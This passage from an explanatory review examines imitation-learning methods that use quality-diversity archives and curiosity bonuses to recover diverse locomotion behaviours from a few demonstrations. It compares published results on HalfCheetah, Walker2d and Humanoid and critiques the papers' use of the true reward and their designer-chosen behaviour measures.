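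Kolev and colleagues tested Dual-Force on the same two tasks, in simulation only. The skills recovered all three walking heights and several routes past the box. Several skills beat the SMODICE policy when a fence blocked one side of the box, but the best skills only equalled it when both sides were blocked.

However, the results include only skills that earned at least half of the expert's return under a reward hidden from the learner. A user with only recordings couldn't apply that filter. The threshold is also much lower than the 90% DOMiNO usually required.

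### Archives, coverage and QD score

The Singapore group used quality-diversity search, which stores its policies in an archive. The designer chooses one or more behaviour measures, such as the share of time each foot touches the ground. The program divides the range of each measure into equal parts to make a grid of cells. In the basic version, the program adds a new policy to the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or if the new policy scores higher than the one already there. Policies therefore compete only with others in the same cell.

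Researchers usually report two numbers:

- Coverage is the percentage of cells that contain a policy.
- The QD score is the sum of the scores of all the policies in the archive.

A high QD score can come from a few excellent policies or many mediocre ones. In an archive of ten cells, three policies that score 100, 90 and 80 give a QD score of 270 and coverage of 30%. Ten policies that each score 30 give a QD score of 300 and coverage of 100%. The second archive has a higher QD score and coverage, although each of its policies scores much lower than any in the first.

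### Behaviour overfitting

When the true reward is unknown, one can learn a reward with GAIL and run a quality-diversity search on it. In *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) identify a problem with this approach, which they call behaviour overfitting. GAIL's discriminator gives high rewards to behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. With only a few demonstrations, it rewards a few ways of moving and penalises the rest, including good ones, so the search settles near the demonstrated behaviours.

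For example, if every demonstrator walks on two legs, a policy that hops forward quickly on one leg looks nothing like the expert, so the discriminator may give it less reward than a policy that shuffles slowly on both.

A later paper from the same group has a simpler remedy. Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, add a bonus whenever an episode's behaviour falls in an empty cell. With GAIL, the reward at each step becomes

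−log(1 − D(s, a)) + q × (1 if the episode lands in an empty cell, otherwise 0),

where D is the discriminator's estimate that the step came from the expert. The program can only measure the behaviour once the episode is over, so it then adds the bonus to every step. The researchers used q = 2. A discriminator that can't tell the learner from the expert gives 0.69 per step, so finding an empty cell is worth about three times as much as perfect imitation. Once a policy fills the cell, the bonus for that cell disappears.

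Wan and colleagues prove that if the bonus were the only reward, any update that increased the policy's expected return would also increase its chance of reaching an empty cell, because the expected return would be that chance multiplied by a constant. The result doesn't hold for the combined reward, since an update can increase the total by imitating better while finding fewer new behaviours.

The bonus works inside PPGA, one of the methods compared with QDAC:

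1. Estimate how to change the current policy to increase the reward and each behaviour measure.
2. Combine these changes in random proportions to make a batch of new policies.
3. Run the new policies and offer each one to the archive.
4. Favour the proportions that improved the archive most, move the current policy in that direction and update the discriminator.

### Results from four demonstrations

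Wan and colleagues tested the bonus on three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, which earn reward for moving forward stably without wasting energy. They measured behaviour by the share of time each of the two feet touched the ground, and divided the possible values into a grid of 2,500 cells. For each body, they first ran PPGA with the true reward. They took the 500 best policies from its archive, chose four that behaved as differently as possible and recorded one episode of each.

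They added the bonus to GAIL and to two of its variants, VAIL and DiffAIL. They also tested three other learned rewards, GIRIL, AIRL and maximum entropy IRL, without the bonus. The table gives the QD score in millions, followed by the coverage, averaged over three runs.

| Source of reward | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 6.54, 95% | 3.66, 78% | 7.38, 62% |
| GAIL | 2.02, 68% | 2.47, 69% | 1.86, 82% |
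| GAIL with bonus | 2.64, 98% | 3.42, 91% | 5.31, 98% |
| VAIL | 3.62, 92% | 2.40, 71% | 5.09, 66% |
| VAIL with bonus | 3.78, 99% | 3.19, 91% | 7.26, 98% |
| DiffAIL | 4.02, 100% | 1.71, 52% | 3.56, 76% |
| DiffAIL with bonus | 3.99, 100% | 2.93, 89% | 8.92, 93% |
| GIRIL | 2.15, 96% | 0.52, 25% | 4.33, 67% |
| AIRL | 3.11, 84% | 2.53, 71% | 2.31, 71% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1.12, 85% | 1.80, 69% | 1.82, 83% |

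The bonus clearly helped on Walker2d and Humanoid. Five of the nine comparisons with and without it were statistically significant, but none of those were on HalfCheetah.

The paper reports that DiffAIL with the bonus beat the expert's QD score on Humanoid by about 20%. The gain came from filling more cells. With the bonus, DiffAIL's policies earned an average of 3,824, compared with 4,700 in the archive trained on the true reward, and its best policy earned 5,598, compared with 9,636. On Humanoid, when the researchers gave PPGA both the true reward and the bonus, it beat every imitation method on every measure except coverage.

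For GAIL with the bonus on Humanoid, increasing the number of demonstrations from one to two raised the QD score from 4.95 million to 5.80 million. Using more made little difference, with scores of 5.70 million for four and 5.82 million for ten. The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used the four best demonstrations instead of four different ones, coverage stayed at 98%, but the policies in the archive were worse and the score fell to 4.07 million.

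They also tested whether the archive helped when conditions changed, by adding hurdles, weakening a knee motor or changing the ground's friction. GAIL with the bonus did at least as well as plain GAIL. The researchers chose a policy for each condition by trying every one in the archive, which could take more than two thousand attempts on a real robot with a damaged knee.

### The Wasserstein method

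Yu and colleagues changed both the bonus and the discriminator. Their bonus depends on single steps instead of whole episodes. It equals 1/(1 + p), where p is the share of past steps that had the same measures as the current one. For a two-legged body, a step has four possibilities: both feet down, only the left, only the right or neither. If both feet were down in 60% of past steps and only the left in 5%, a step with both feet down earns 0.63 and a step with only the left down earns 0.95. The bonus never falls below 0.5, so it doesn't switch off as the later version does.

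Counting steps can separate behaviours that have the same averages. For example, a body that stands on one foot at a time, switching regularly, has each foot down half the time, and so does one that jumps with both feet together.

The discriminator in this method also receives the step's behaviour measures, so it can score a hop differently from a two-footed step. To make its training more stable, a second network compresses each step into a short code. The discriminator then estimates the Wasserstein distance between the expert's codes and the learner's, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution of codes into the other.

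The tests used the same three bodies, with four demonstrations for each. The next table gives QD scores, in millions, for the full method and for versions with one part removed. PWIL, another imitation method based on the Wasserstein distance, was the only baseline to beat the full method on any body.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 6.75 | 3.64 | 5.71 |
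| Full method | 3.80 | 3.07 | 6.40 |
| Without Wasserstein training | 3.07 | 1.89 | 3.26 |
| Without measures in the discriminator | 2.66 | 2.55 | 4.97 |
| Without the bonus | 3.79 | 2.37 | 3.54 |
| PWIL | 4.17 | 2.27 | 1.12 |

(The paper prints three of the HalfCheetah scores ten times larger, but the percentages in its text match the values here.)

The full method covered 98%, 87% and 75% of the cells on the three bodies. PWIL covered 92% on Humanoid but had by far the lowest QD score there, because its policies earned only 492 on average. Wasserstein training and the bonus each made a significant difference on Walker2d and Humanoid. Giving the discriminator the measures raised the score on all three bodies, but none of those gains was statistically significant with three runs of each version.

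Yu and colleagues report that the method beat the expert on Humanoid by 12%. That figure depends on an expert score of 5.71 million. Wan and colleagues later reported 7.38 million for the same expert method, with a standard deviation of 2.37 million, so the difference between the two expert scores may be due to chance.

Neither paper tests whether the individual policies are near-optimal, but the published figures allow a rough check. In the versions with a bonus, the best policy earned on average 32% to 89% of the best reward that PPGA reached with the true reward. The highest figure came from the Wasserstein method without measures in the discriminator, on Humanoid, and no other version passed 75% on any body. If near-optimal meant at least 90% of PPGA's best reward, most of these archives would contain no near-optimal policies. On Humanoid, even the best policies usually earned less than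 the weakest demonstration, which earned 7,806. On Walker2d, the best policies from several versions beat all four demonstrations. Wan and colleagues say that the best reward takes longer to rise when the program has more cells to improve.

### Judging behaviours that nobody demonstrated

Both papers report scores computed with the true simulator reward. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a method, and Abbeel and Ng did the same in 2004. But Wan and colleagues also use the true reward during the search. They train the policies with the learned reward and use "oracle fitness evaluations", meaning scores from the true reward, to decide which ones enter the archive.

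The program also uses improvements in the archive to choose the direction of the search, so the true reward affects which policies it finds as well as which ones it keeps. A user with only four demonstrations would not have the true reward. It is less clear which reward the earlier Wasserstein method used for its archive. Its pseudocode scores new policies with the learned reward, but a remark by Wan and colleagues could mean that it used the true reward.

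Wan and colleagues say they used the true reward to stop errors in the learned reward from building up. In preliminary experiments that updated the archive with learned rewards, they saw "significant performance declines", and they leave the problem to future work. They don't give figures for the decline, so we can't tell from the published scores how well the method would work without the true reward.

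One cause is that the discriminator changes during training. Suppose its early scores are too generous, and it gives a clumsy hop 800. Later its scores become lower overall, and it gives a much better hop 500. The archive would keep the clumsy hop. Rescoring the old policies with the latest discriminator would remove this inconsistency, but the latest discriminator could still score hops inaccurately.

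The archive does help in one way, because the learned reward only has to rank policies within a cell, not compare one behaviour with another. Suppose the hospital robot's expert always takes the north corridor, and the designer's measure is the share of trips through the south one. The discriminator gives the south corridor low scores because the expert was never there. But this affects every policy in the south cell, so the one that reaches the bay soonest and stays there, as the expert does, can still score highest in that cell.

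The demonstrations don't show whether the robot should use the south corridor at all. The expert may have gone north because both routes were equally good and she needed only one, or because the south corridor runs past sleeping patients. Her demonstrations would be the same in either case, and a bonus for empty cells would send the robot south in both. This problem doesn't arise in the tests on simulated bodies, because their true reward has no hidden penalty for an unusual gait.

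### Who chooses the behaviour measures

In all these methods, the designer decides what counts as a different behaviour. For the walking task, Kolev and colleagues measured diversity by the positions of Solo12's joints, as a substitute for body height, which the data didn't record. For the box task, they used the robot's velocities because the recorded robots approached the box from different directions and at different speeds. In both cases they already knew how the recordings varied, but someone with unfamiliar data would have to guess.

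If foot contact is the measure, two humanoids that walk in the same rhythm compete for one cell, even if one faces forwards and the other sideways. Choosing this measure can also create cells that have no good solution, such as the cell for humanoids that keep both feet on the ground all the time and so can't run.

Wan and colleagues tried other measures with GAIL, including the direction a humanoid faces, the height of its lower foot and, for a four-legged ant, each foot's contact with the ground. The bonus raised the average QD score in every test, and it raised coverage from 53% to 96% when the measure was the direction a humanoid faces. On the ant, the archive covered 77% of the cells, but the QD score, which adds up the policies' rewards, still averaged about −53,000, with a standard deviation of about 383,000.

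A program can also learn the measures. Wan and colleagues point to QDHF, a method that fits the measures to human preferences, and suggest that a person could judge which behaviours are new. A nurse watching the hospital robot would probably count the north and south corridors as different routes without anyone defining a feature for them. She might also object to one of the routes, and her objection would add information missing from the demonstrations.
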